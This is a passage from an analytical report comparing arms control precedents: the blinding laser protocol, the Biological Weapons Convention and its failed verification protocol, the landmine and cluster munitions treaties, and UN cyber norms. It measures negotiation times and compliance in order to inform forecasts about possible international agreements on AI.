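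States banned blinding lasers before mass production, but arguably not before deployment. When the protocol took effect, the ICRC said that no weapon had been outlawed before deployment since exploding bullets in 1868 (Acronym Institute, *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, 1998). That overlooks the 1899 ban on gas projectiles. Britain had also put the Laser Dazzle Sight on warships in the early 1980s, and Doswald-Beck counts it as a deployed blinding laser. In 1991 a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American soldier who was looking through a rangefinder. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that the ICRC called the soldier one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon.

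Sceptics accept that the ban worked but doubt that it can be repeated. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof calls it "by far the most successful ban on a new type of weaponry". In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) combines her own historical study with one by Sean Watts to list conditions that favour a ban. These include a weapon that is not very effective, other ways to achieve the same military purpose, effects that states already understand, and a clear, narrow prohibition. Blinding lasers met most of these conditions. Governments knew what they were giving up, and they could still dazzle an enemy or use lasers to aim other weapons.

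Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, also credit the narrow scope and the permission for dazzlers. They add that early bans are more likely to succeed when they address what a weapon is meant to do, since technical details may change. Protocol IV specifies no wavelength or power level, so a new type of laser does not make it obsolete.

The main question is how much military value states gave up. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said in 1995 that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. Yet Arkin reports that the US Army, the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command had drawn up requirements for small laser systems by 1992. The Army had also just ordered the first 20 rifle-mounted lasers in a programme expected to cost $250 million. Scharre and Lamberth think blinding lasers would undoubtedly have had military value.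 The weapon therefore seems to have had some military value, but there is strong evidence that states had adequate substitutes. The US opposed a ban in January 1995 because it might restrict other lasers, and the final text removed most of that risk.

Human Rights Watch concedes in a 2015 report that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare", but argues that a more revolutionary weapon makes an early ban more urgent. That is a reason to want a ban, but it does not raise the probability that governments will agree to one, which is what a forecast has to estimate.

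The timing also limits what the case shows about early action. In 1986 most governments ignored the proposal because the weapon seemed imaginary. They took it seriously once two companies had products ready, but before armies depended on them. A technology that moves from prototype to wide use within a year or two would leave diplomats much less time than lasers did.

### Compliance

Nobody has shown that a party has breached Protocol IV. Crootof wrote in 2015 that no party had violated it and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Scharre and Lamberth found in 2022 that no military had fielded them, although many could build them. Norinco also appears to have withdrawn its weapon from the market after 1995.

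This record is largely an absence of reports. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that the protocol provides for no inspections, declarations of stocks or penalties. A party could lawfully keep blinding lasers in storage. Widespread use in war would be hard to hide because it would leave many soldiers with burned retinas. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence about use than about stockpiles.

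The incident closest to a breach took place in the South China Sea on 6 February 2023. The Philippine Coast Guard accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding the crew of a Philippine coast guard vessel with a laser (Radio Free Asia, *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser*, 2023). The protocol covers weapons designed to blind permanently, and there is no public evidence that this laser was one. It is also uncertain whether the protocol applied, since the ships were not in an armed conflict and China, unlike some parties, has not declared that it will observe the rules in peacetime.

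Other military lasers are spreading. In August 2026 US forces in southern Texas used one to shoot down three drones flown by Mexican drug cartels (Stone 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). Days later the US Navy's top officer ordered the service to get high-energy lasers to sailors as soon as possible (Ceder 2026, *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights*). Protocol IV permits lasers that destroy drones, but a beam strong enough to do so can also blind people. As more forces acquire these lasers, investigators will find it harder to tell a deliberate blinding from an accident.

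### Durations and results

Both durations depend on the starting date. Arkin dates Sweden's first proposal to 1973 but gives no details. Counting from that year would make the time from proposal 22 years. Counting from the 1986 draft resolution, which is better documented, makes it about nine years. The December 1993 mandate allowed talks on new protocols but did not require them. Counting instead from January 1995, when states began to negotiate on lasers, would cut the time from mandate to nine months.

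| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time from proposal (1986 to October 1995) | About 9 years |
| Time from mandate (December 1993 to October 1995) | 1 year 10 months |
| 1. Text adopted | Yes, 13 October 1995 |
| 2. Binding and in force | Yes, since 30 July 1998 |
| 3. Leading military powers bound | Yes, since the United States joined in 2009 |
| 4. Compliance independently verified | No |
| 5. Behaviour has kept to it | Yes, provisionally; no breach shown |

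## The Biological Weapons Convention

States banned blinding lasers before any army had equipped its soldiers with them, but when they banned biological weapons, which use microorganisms or toxins to cause disease, both superpowers already had advanced programmes. The American programme included a laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and an open-air testing site at Dugway, Utah (Tucker and Mahan, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, 2009). Even so, states adopted the Biological Weapons Convention a little over three years after Britain first suggested it. In the 1990s they began negotiating a protocol to verify compliance, but the talks collapsed after almost seven years without agreement on a text.

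### Negotiating the ban

Disarmament talks after the Second World War dealt with biological and chemical weapons together and, according to UNODA, made no progress for many years. Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first, in a working paper that CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* dates to 6 August 1968. The paper's author, the minister Fred Mulley, presented a full draft convention to the disarmament committee in Geneva on 10 July 1969, according to a CBW Events chronology.

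The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. That would have been awkward for the United States because it was using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. In 1969 most UN members backed a resolution declaring that the Geneva Protocol already prohibited the use of such chemicals in war. The historian Susan Wright notes that only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it. A treaty on biological weapons alone avoided the dispute over these chemicals.

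On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970. A six-month government review had concluded that the weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage.

That conclusion, which makes the ban look easy, may not have been the only reason for it. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale. The article finds it plausible that US planners feared poorer hostile states would acquire them as a cheap answer to American nuclear weapons, and that Nixon wanted to persuade those states that the weapons were not worth the effort. Criticism of the herbicides used in Vietnam probably also played a part.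 These explanations are compatible. The United States had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it had little need of germ weapons and good reason to discourage others from building them, though the Soviet leadership valued them more highly.

The Soviet Union held out for sixteen months after Nixon's announcement. In March 1971 it dropped its demand for a combined treaty and submitted a draft similar to the British one. *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, calls this a sudden change of policy after two years of criticism. The superpowers submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention on 16 December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, as the international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov records. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, after 22 states had ratified it, including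 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

### What made it quick

Treating biological weapons separately let negotiators set aside chemical weapons, the harder half of the problem. They promised to continue talks on chemical weapons, but a ban took until 1993. Because Nixon had already renounced biological weapons, the United States would give up nothing more by signing and had an interest in binding other countries to the same choice.

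The negotiators also left out inspections. Britain had wanted the UN Secretary-General to investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons, but the final draft contained no such provision. The convention instead allows a state that suspects a breach to complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each had a veto. Britain refused to sponsor the superpowers' draft, the *Financial Times* reported the day after they submitted it. Hansard (1971), the record of British parliamentary debates, records that a member of parliament asked in November 1971 whether the government would try to restore the investigation provision.

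Nobody can say how much time each of these choices saved, but the dates suggest that the main obstacle was disagreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The talks were stuck for almost two years after the first British draft, then took only nine months once the Soviet Union changed its position. An AI agreement might also come quickly after a long deadlock if the leading powers settled their differences, and a forecast extrapolated from the slow years would not predict it.

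### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From about 1974, Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose official business was civilian biotechnology, did much of the work. Former insiders put the programme's workforce in the tens of thousands. Its scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, said that a single plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year if war came. Such figures depend heavily on the accounts of people who left the programme, so its exact size is uncertain.

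The first public sign was an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not prove it, and scientists disagreed for years about which account was right. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British officials toured several Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts hid a good deal, but the visitors saw enough to conclude that the work was offensive.

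In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin banned further work on biological weapons. *Izvestiya* ran the news under the headline "This Means Work Was Under Way", according to CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, writes that the programme "supposedly" closed that year. The caution is reasonable, because Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

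A major power thus broke the treaty on a huge scale, and about fourteen years passed between the treaty's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. Satellites could count missile silos, but a factory that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. The convention's definition reflects this overlap by banning every biological agent or toxin unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit the purpose. This wording covers undiscovered pathogens, so the ban does not become outdated. It also means that an inspector has to judge a laboratory's purpose as well as its contents.

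It is harder to show that the lack of inspections caused the cheating. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and no inspector could reassure them. Regular visits might have deterred the Soviet programme or exposed it earlier, as the 1991 tour suggests. But Moscow rejected intrusive inspections on its territory until the 1980s, so insisting on them in 1971 would probably have meant no treaty.

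Some analysts still count the ban as a success. Scharre and Lamberth list it among the most successful arms control agreements, though they acknowledge that some states violated it. Richard Guthrie, who writes the reports for CBW Events, argues that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. Few states have built these weapons and hardly any have used them since 1975, but this may also be because they are hard to control on a battlefield and could infect the attacker's own side. It is therefore uncertain how much credit the treaty deserves, though the Soviet Union certainly violated it.

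### The verification protocol

The revelations about the Soviet Union and, after the 1991 Gulf War, about Iraq's biological weapons gave governments a reason to try again. In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of experts to study possible verification methods. Dando and Whitby (2025), who supported the effort from outside government, recall that a special conference agreed in September 1994 on a mandate to strengthen the convention. Negotiations began in January 1995.

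By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, laboratories that handled the most dangerous pathogens, and certain other facilities. A new international organisation would have visited some of these sites to check that the declarations were complete, and could have investigated suspected violations.

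On 25 July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that changing it would not help. He said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons, and would allow visits that could expose military and commercial secrets. The United States also worried that the protocol would weaken export controls, which some developing countries wanted to loosen. The talks stopped in August with no agreed text (Mathews 2022, *Efforts to Strengthen the BTWC with a Legally Binding Protocol*).

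Supporters of the protocol replied that it should not be judged by whether it could find every hidden laboratory, since no inspection system could. They argued that declarations, visits and the threat of an investigation would make a secret programme riskier and more expensive, whereas the existing convention offered almost no such checks. On secrecy, they pointed out that the draft let a host restrict what visitors saw, and that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention were already visiting commercial plants without ruining the industry. Some critics added that American negotiators had pressed for limits on visits and so had contributed to the weakness they now objected to.

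The supporters have the stronger argument about standards, because a measure can be useful without catching every violator. Their reply on secrecy is less complete. The more a host country can hide to protect legitimate secrets, the more easily it can hide a weapons programme, so a text that met one American objection would have made the other worse. Rival governments face this trade-off between transparency and security with many weapons, but it is especially severe in biology because civilian and military equipment is often identical.

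Wan and colleagues attribute the failure to "major powers", but only the United States openly rejected the final text. Other governments had worked to weaken parts of it during the talks, and some may have been glad that Washington took the blame. Under the consensus rule, one objection was enough to block the text. Later in 2001, the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. Mathews notes that some members tried and failed to restart negotiations at the 2011 review conference.

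### The working group since 2022

The members hold a review conference about every five years. The one in 2022 set up a working group on seven topics, including scientific developments, transparency, international cooperation, and compliance and verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided, later said the conference had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock". The conference gave the group 60 working days over four years and encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025.

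The group missed that date. When the convention's members met in December 2025 to act on the group's conclusions, Russia blocked the agenda and the meeting ended after a day. The group held further sessions in 2026. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February delegates raised the share of the draft report they had agreed on, formally or informally, from roughly 60 to 75 per cent. By the end of August the figure was 93.5 per cent, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

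That number makes the talks look closer to success than they were. Delegates agreed each paragraph on the assumption that they would later accept the whole report, and if they do not, nobody is bound by the parts. They also left the hardest questions until last:

- Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to export biological materials and equipment to them, while exporters want to keep the final say.
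- Delegations disagree about whether the new bodies should work by consensus.
- Some want the annual meeting of members to take decisions between review conferences, and others want to reserve that power for the review conferences.

CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States was also alone in its position on some points. In August it opposed letting non-members of the convention, such as the European Union, pay into a cooperation fund, and other delegations could not work out why.

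Delegates agreed in February that the 2027 review conference should set up another working group on verification, but they could not agree on what it should examine. The United States wanted to restrict it to Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks. Other delegations wanted it to cover more of the convention, in some cases including the promise of peaceful cooperation in Article X. Delegates also disagreed about whether every verification measure must be legally binding. So even if the current talks succeed completely, they will lead to more talks about verification, a quarter of a century after states had a full draft to consider.

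The group's tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus so that the review conference could act without delay, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported. He noted that the convention still has no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Bencini had warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix, writing after the August session in NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), also questioned whether delegates had made enough progress to finish on time. The review conference is due in 2027, and the one after that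 in 2032.

### The American proposal for AI verification

During these talks, the United States seemed to change its position. On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, saw the announcement as an opportunity, and NTI also welcomed it.

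The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a researcher who had attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, describes how little followed. The passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the government published no plan to go with it. When the working group met in December 2025, the American delegation submitted no paper on the idea. Instead, it held a lunchtime event where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. DiNanno mentioned verification again at the end of his speech, without connecting it to AI.

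*How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) sets out a sensible version of the proposal, in which AI helps analysts but does not replace human judgement about whether a state has broken the treaty. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could improve how members collect and compare information but cannot create a verification regime to which they have not agreed. Inspectors, for example, would still need the right to enter a laboratory. In 2026 American delegates were still trying to narrow the scope of future talks on verification, and in August they questioned a reference to legally binding measures. The speech therefore seems to have had little effect on the US negotiating position, and a forecaster should give it much less weight than a draft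 text.

### Durations and results

The ban had no separate mandate, because the Geneva committee was a standing body that could take up any disarmament proposal. The British draft of July 1969 is the nearest equivalent to a decision to negotiate. For the protocol, the 1991 decision to study verification counts as the first proposal. States never adopted a protocol text, so the table gives the time that had passed by December 2026. A reader who considers the attempt over would count to August 2001 instead, about ten years after the proposal and just under seven after the mandate.

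| Measure | Ban on biological weapons | Verification protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Time from proposal | 3 years 4 months (August 1968 to December 1971) | No text after 35 years |
| Time from mandate | About 2 years 5 months (July 1969 to December 1971) | No text after 32 years |
| 1. Text adopted | Yes, 16 December 1971 | No |
| 2. Binding and in force | Yes, since 26 March 1975 | No |
| 3. Leading military powers bound | Yes; China and France joined in 1984 | No |
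| 4. Compliance independently verified | No | No |
| 5. Behaviour has kept to it | No; the Soviet Union ran a secret programme | Not applicable |

The ban now has 189 parties (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). It passes the first three tests as clearly as any agreement in the record and fails the last two. Counting the successful negotiation of the ban and the failed negotiation of the protocol as one case would hide the failure.

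## Cluster munitions and landmines: treaties made without the largest military powers

One delegation's objection ended the talks on verifying the biological weapons ban. A single country could also block a ban on landmines, and later cluster munitions, in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Both times, governments that wanted a ban moved the negotiation elsewhere, invited any country that shared their aim, and finished a text in little more than a year. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Since 2025, Lithuania has left both, and four other European countries have left the landmine treaty.

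Landmines and cluster munitions were already old weapons when states negotiated the treaties banning them. Armies had laid mines for more than a century, and American aircraft had dropped cluster bombs on Laos in the 1960s. The two cases are therefore weak evidence on whether states will limit an emerging technology, but much better evidence on what a coalition gains and loses when it leaves a deadlocked forum to negotiate its own treaty.

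### The Ottawa model

The CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines in May 1996 but stopped short of a ban, which the heaviest users of mines would have vetoed. That October, Canada hosted a conference of 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished ban (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Canada then worked with small and middle-sized powers and with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups, and kept the talks out of the UN's consensus bodies.

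Delegates settled the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for the mines that protect South Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States stayed out of the treaty. In the CCW, it could have held up the treaty until it got the exception. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September, 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. Global Rift quotes Canada's Library of Parliament as calling this the fastest entry into force of any multilateral arms treaty.

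Parties may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields. America's allies also worried about their soldiers fighting beside an army that still used mines. The United Nations' record of the treaty, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, includes declarations by Australia, Britain, Canada, the Czech Republic and Poland that merely taking part in such joint operations does not breach the ban.

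### From Geneva to Dublin

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many submunitions fail to explode when they land and can kill civilians years later. Sweden and six other countries tried to get anti-personnel cluster munitions banned in 1974, during talks on the laws of war, but failed.

Governments again proposed limits on cluster munitions after Israel used them heavily in Lebanon in the summer of 2006. At the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that November, Austria, Ireland, Mexico and others asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. The conference agreed only to further expert discussions, and Norway announced that it would start separate talks.

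In February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments meeting in Oslo endorsed a declaration committing them to conclude, by the end of 2008, a treaty banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The declaration didn't specify which munitions those were, so a government with large stocks could endorse it before knowing what it would have to destroy. After meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008. It opened for signature in Oslo on 3 December and entered into force on 1 August 2010, six months after the thirtieth ratification. The convention sets deadlines of eight years for destroying stocks and ten for clearing contaminated land, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025).

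Two compromises in Dublin made it easier for armed forces to accept the ban. The treaty's definition of cluster munitions excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target and can destroy or disable itself, so European armies could keep some advanced anti-tank shells. Article 21 allows parties to conduct military operations with countries outside the treaty, which America's allies had addressed in separate declarations in the case of landmines.

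### Why it was quick

Wan and colleagues name four differences between the Oslo process and the CCW. In the Oslo process, states committed to a shared goal before they negotiated, set a deadline, could vote, and included campaign groups in the talks. The Ottawa process had the same four features. More than a hundred governments finished the cluster munitions treaty in fifteen months, even though Moser and Rose found that trade talks slow down as the number of parties rises.

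The shared goal probably explains much of this. Governments that rejected a ban had little reason to come, so those present were already close to agreement, and a vote matters less in such a group. Delegates in Dublin never needed to vote, although knowing that a vote was possible must have discouraged anyone from holding out for an exception.

Only two cases share all four features, so nobody can say how much each feature contributed. Nobody can separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the United States, Russia and China being absent, either. If all three had come to Dublin and voted, they might have lost and walked out, as the United States did in 1997, or they might have brought enough allies to weaken the text. Wan and colleagues recommend the same route for autonomous weapons and accept that it would not immediately bind the largest military powers.

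### The rival protocol

The Oslo process also revived talks in the CCW. In November 2007, with a separate treaty on the way, the CCW's parties gave their experts the negotiating mandate they had refused a year earlier. Four years of talks produced a draft protocol, which went to the review conference in November 2011. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. States could have kept newer ones that met a technical standard meant to limit duds, and would have had up to twelve years to phase out the rest.

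The United States pressed hardest for this text, with support from other countries that had large stocks and had stayed out of the Oslo treaty. It argued that a modest rule binding the main owners would do more good than a strict one they ignored. The American delegation said the protocol would immediately prohibit more than two million munitions in the US arsenal.

About fifty states objected, most of them members or signatories of the Oslo treaty. They argued that a second, weaker agreement would give legal cover to weapons that more than a hundred governments had agreed to ban. Because the CCW works by consensus, their opposition was enough to end the 2011 conference without a text. The same rule had kept a strict ban out of the CCW in 2006.

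The American figure was larger than the 1.49 million munitions that parties to the Oslo treaty have since destroyed. But it overstates what the world lost when the draft failed in 2011, because munitions from before 1980 were already more than thirty years old and armies would have had to retire many of them anyway. The opponents' worry about legal cover was also reasonable, since the draft would have expressly permitted the newer types that armies most wanted to keep. But because the opponents defeated the draft, no treaty specifically on cluster munitions binds the United States, Russia or China today.

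### What the parties have done

The members' record is strong. Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaigners' annual survey, reports that 42 parties have destroyed all the stocks they declared, which held 179 million submunitions. Six parties keep small numbers for training and research, which the treaty allows. UN News (2025) reports that 18 countries have stopped producing the weapon and that all but Argentina have joined the treaty.

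Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions since 2008 by any party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The weapons were used in May 2026 in northern Mali, which is a party, but investigators could not establish who used them. Mines Action Canada (2026) also reports no confirmed production or transfer by any party.

This evidence comes largely from campaigners who want the treaty to succeed and from governments' reports on themselves. Handicap International notes that only about half of the parties regularly submit the required annual report. Still, using these weapons in war leaves remnants that investigators can identify, and campaigners have been quick to publicise suspicious cases.

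In August 2026 the US State Department notified Congress of a plan to move almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. Bulgaria is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bars parties from transferring the weapons or helping others to do so. If Bulgaria allows the shipment to cross its territory, that will be hard to reconcile with the treaty.

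It is less certain how much the treaty affected its members' conduct than what they did. Governments that expected to need cluster munitions could decline to join, so the members are a self-selected group. The treaty must still have changed something, because states rarely scrap so many usable weapons at once without a reason, and its fixed deadline gave them one.

### Use outside the treaty and the claim of stigma

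Supporters of both treaties argue that a ban also changes the conduct of countries that reject it, by making the weapon shameful to use. Global Rift says that the main countries outside the landmine treaty largely avoided using mines for years. Wan and colleagues assert that the Oslo treaty imposed "real reputational costs" on users of cluster munitions. They don't measure this effect, and doing so would be hard because nobody knows how often these countries would have used cluster munitions without the treaty.

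Some behaviour fits the claim. In 2012 Syria's government denied having cluster munitions even as evidence of its attacks with them accumulated, which suggests that it thought an admission would damage it. Saudi Arabia admitted in 2016 that its coalition had dropped British-made cluster munitions in Yemen and promised to stop using that type. In 2008 the Pentagon adopted a policy that by the end of 2018 it would give up all cluster munitions that left more than one per cent of their submunitions unexploded. Israel, which has not joined the treaty, announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped producing them.

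But several of these examples of restraint did not last. The Pentagon withdrew its deadline in 2017. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. Syrian forces kept using the weapon for years despite the denials, and Russia joined the fighting there in 2015.

The stigma against cluster munitions did not prevent their use in the war in Ukraine, its most demanding test. Russia has used them repeatedly since its invasion in 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. It required Ukraine to fire them only at Russian forces in occupied territory and away from populated areas, according to the Kyiv Independent (2025). This condition may reflect the stigma,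 though Ukraine had its own reason to be careful, since the duds would land on its own soil.

Other figures also point to a norm that is weakening among countries outside the treaty:

| Indicator | Finding |
|---|---|
| Countries outside the treaty that used cluster munitions, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| Recorded casualties worldwide in 2025 | At least 1,063, of which 927 in Ukraine |
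| Countries that produce the weapon or reserve the right to | 18, none of them parties |
| Countries with evidence of new production | 4 in the 2025 survey, 9 in the 2026 survey |

The rise in production may partly reflect better information. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) named Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and South Korea. The next edition dropped Iran and added China, India, Israel, Poland, Romania and Russia.

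Support for the treaty looks stronger in UN votes. In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 that have not joined the treaty, voted for the General Assembly's annual resolution on it. But voting for a resolution requires very little of a government. Only the United States and Russia voted against it, the United States for the first time.

UN News reports that only ten countries used cluster munitions in the treaty's first fifteen years. This could reflect restraint, but also the small number of countries that both owned the weapon and fought a war suited to it. The evidence suggests that the treaty had a modest effect on governments that could do without the weapon and very little on those that thought they needed it. This fits Scharre and Lamberth's view that fear of retaliation, not disapproval, restrains armies. Ukraine, for example, had little retaliation left to fear once Russia had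 started using the weapon.

### The withdrawals

Lithuania began to consider leaving the cluster munitions treaty in 2023, after the United States started delivering cluster munitions to Ukraine, according to Humanity & Inclusion (2024). Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024. No state had left the treaty before. The government said the security situation required "a full spectrum of defensive tools, including cluster munitions", in a statement quoted by the news agency BSS. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty followed within months.

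| State | Treaty | Notice given | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that the five withdrawals from the treaty are the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited the threat from Russia. Finland and Poland had become parties only in 2012, when a land war with Russia seemed remote.

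They left lawfully. Both treaties require six months' notice, and a state that is at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends, so Ukraine could not leave this way. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the landmine treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) notes that the treaty does not allow suspension. It also reports that the campaigners' latest survey found that Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines. A year earlier, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) had reported only growing indications of such use, on an unclear scale. It also recorded Thailand's accusation that Cambodia, another party, had laid mines along their border, which Cambodia denied.

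Five departures from the landmine treaty, which has 166 parties, are a loss of 3 per cent, and some countries are still joining, including Lebanon on 1 May 2026 (United Nations, *Lebanon*, 2026). But the losses are more serious than the percentage suggests, because a ban has the most effect where a government would otherwise want the weapon, and the five left when mines became valuable to them again. A forecast for a similar agreement on AI should therefore allow for members leaving once a rival gains an advantage from the technology.

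### Durations and results

Secondary sources disagree about membership, mostly because they confuse signatories with parties. The UN's record of 166 parties to the landmine treaty predates five withdrawals. Subtracting those and adding Lebanon gives 162, the number that the treaty's secretariat reports (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2026). The cluster munitions treaty has 112 parties, and another 12 states have signed without ratifying. Human Rights Watch counts both groups as members, for a total of 124. Wan and colleagues refer to 111 signatories, but the UN lists 108; 111 was the number of parties between Lithuania's departure and Vanuatu's accession in September 2025.

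The durations depend heavily on which proposal counts as the first. Sweden proposed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in the CCW's preparatory talks in 1994, two years before Axworthy's invitation. For cluster munitions, choosing the 1974 proposal over the 2006 one adds more than thirty years. Under the strict definition, the duration is measured from 1974, so the treaty came quickly only after a coalition had formed. Axworthy's invitation and the Oslo declaration are treated as the two mandates. The failed CCW protocol is listed separately, with the time elapsed by December 2026 and, in brackets, the time until the talks collapsed.

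| Measure | Landmine treaty | Cluster munitions treaty | CCW protocol on cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from proposal | About 3 years (1994 to September 1997) | 34 years from 1974; 1 year 6 months from November 2006 | No text after 20 years (5) |
| Time from mandate | 11 months (October 1996 to September 1997) | 1 year 3 months (February 2007 to May 2008) | No text after 19 years (4) |
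| 1. Text adopted | Yes, 18 September 1997 | Yes, 30 May 2008 | No |
| 2. Binding and in force | Yes, since 1 March 1999 | Yes, since 1 August 2010 | No |
| 3. Leading military powers bound | No; the United States, Russia and China are outside | No; the same three are outside | No |
| 4. Compliance independently verified | No; parties report on themselves | No; parties report on themselves | No |
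| 5. Behaviour has kept to it | No; Ukraine has used mines while a party | Yes, provisionally, among parties | Not applicable |

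## Norms for state behaviour in cyberspace

The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the binding treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, but in 2015 all three accepted voluntary rules for cyber operations, in which a government uses code to spy on, disrupt or damage another country's networks. This came almost seventeen years after Russia first raised the subject at the United Nations. In September 2015, the United States and China took about two weeks to agree on a narrower promise about commercial hacking.

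### From the first resolution to the eleven norms

Russia took the subject to the UN General Assembly in September 1998. Its first draft resolution raised the possibility of prohibiting especially dangerous "information weapons", but the version the Assembly adopted that December only invited governments to send in their views.

The Assembly later referred the problem to a series of Groups of Governmental Experts, in which 15 to 25 states tried to write a report by consensus. The first group began in 2004 and failed to agree on one. The third, which included the United States, Russia and China, concluded in 2013 that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace. This made it harder for a government to argue that the Charter's ban on the use of force did not cover computer attacks. The experts did not settle how the law applies, such as how much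 damage a cyber attack must do before the victim may respond with force.

In July 2015 a fourth group, of 20 states, listed eleven voluntary norms, and in December the General Assembly called on all its members to be guided by them. Several norms concern cooperation, such as helping a country that is under attack. Others restrict what governments do:

- A state should not conduct or knowingly support an operation, contrary to its obligations under international law, that intentionally damages critical infrastructure (such as power grids and hospitals) or stops it from serving the public.
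- A state should not harm another country's computer emergency response teams, the specialists who repair networks after an attack, or use its own teams to attack others.
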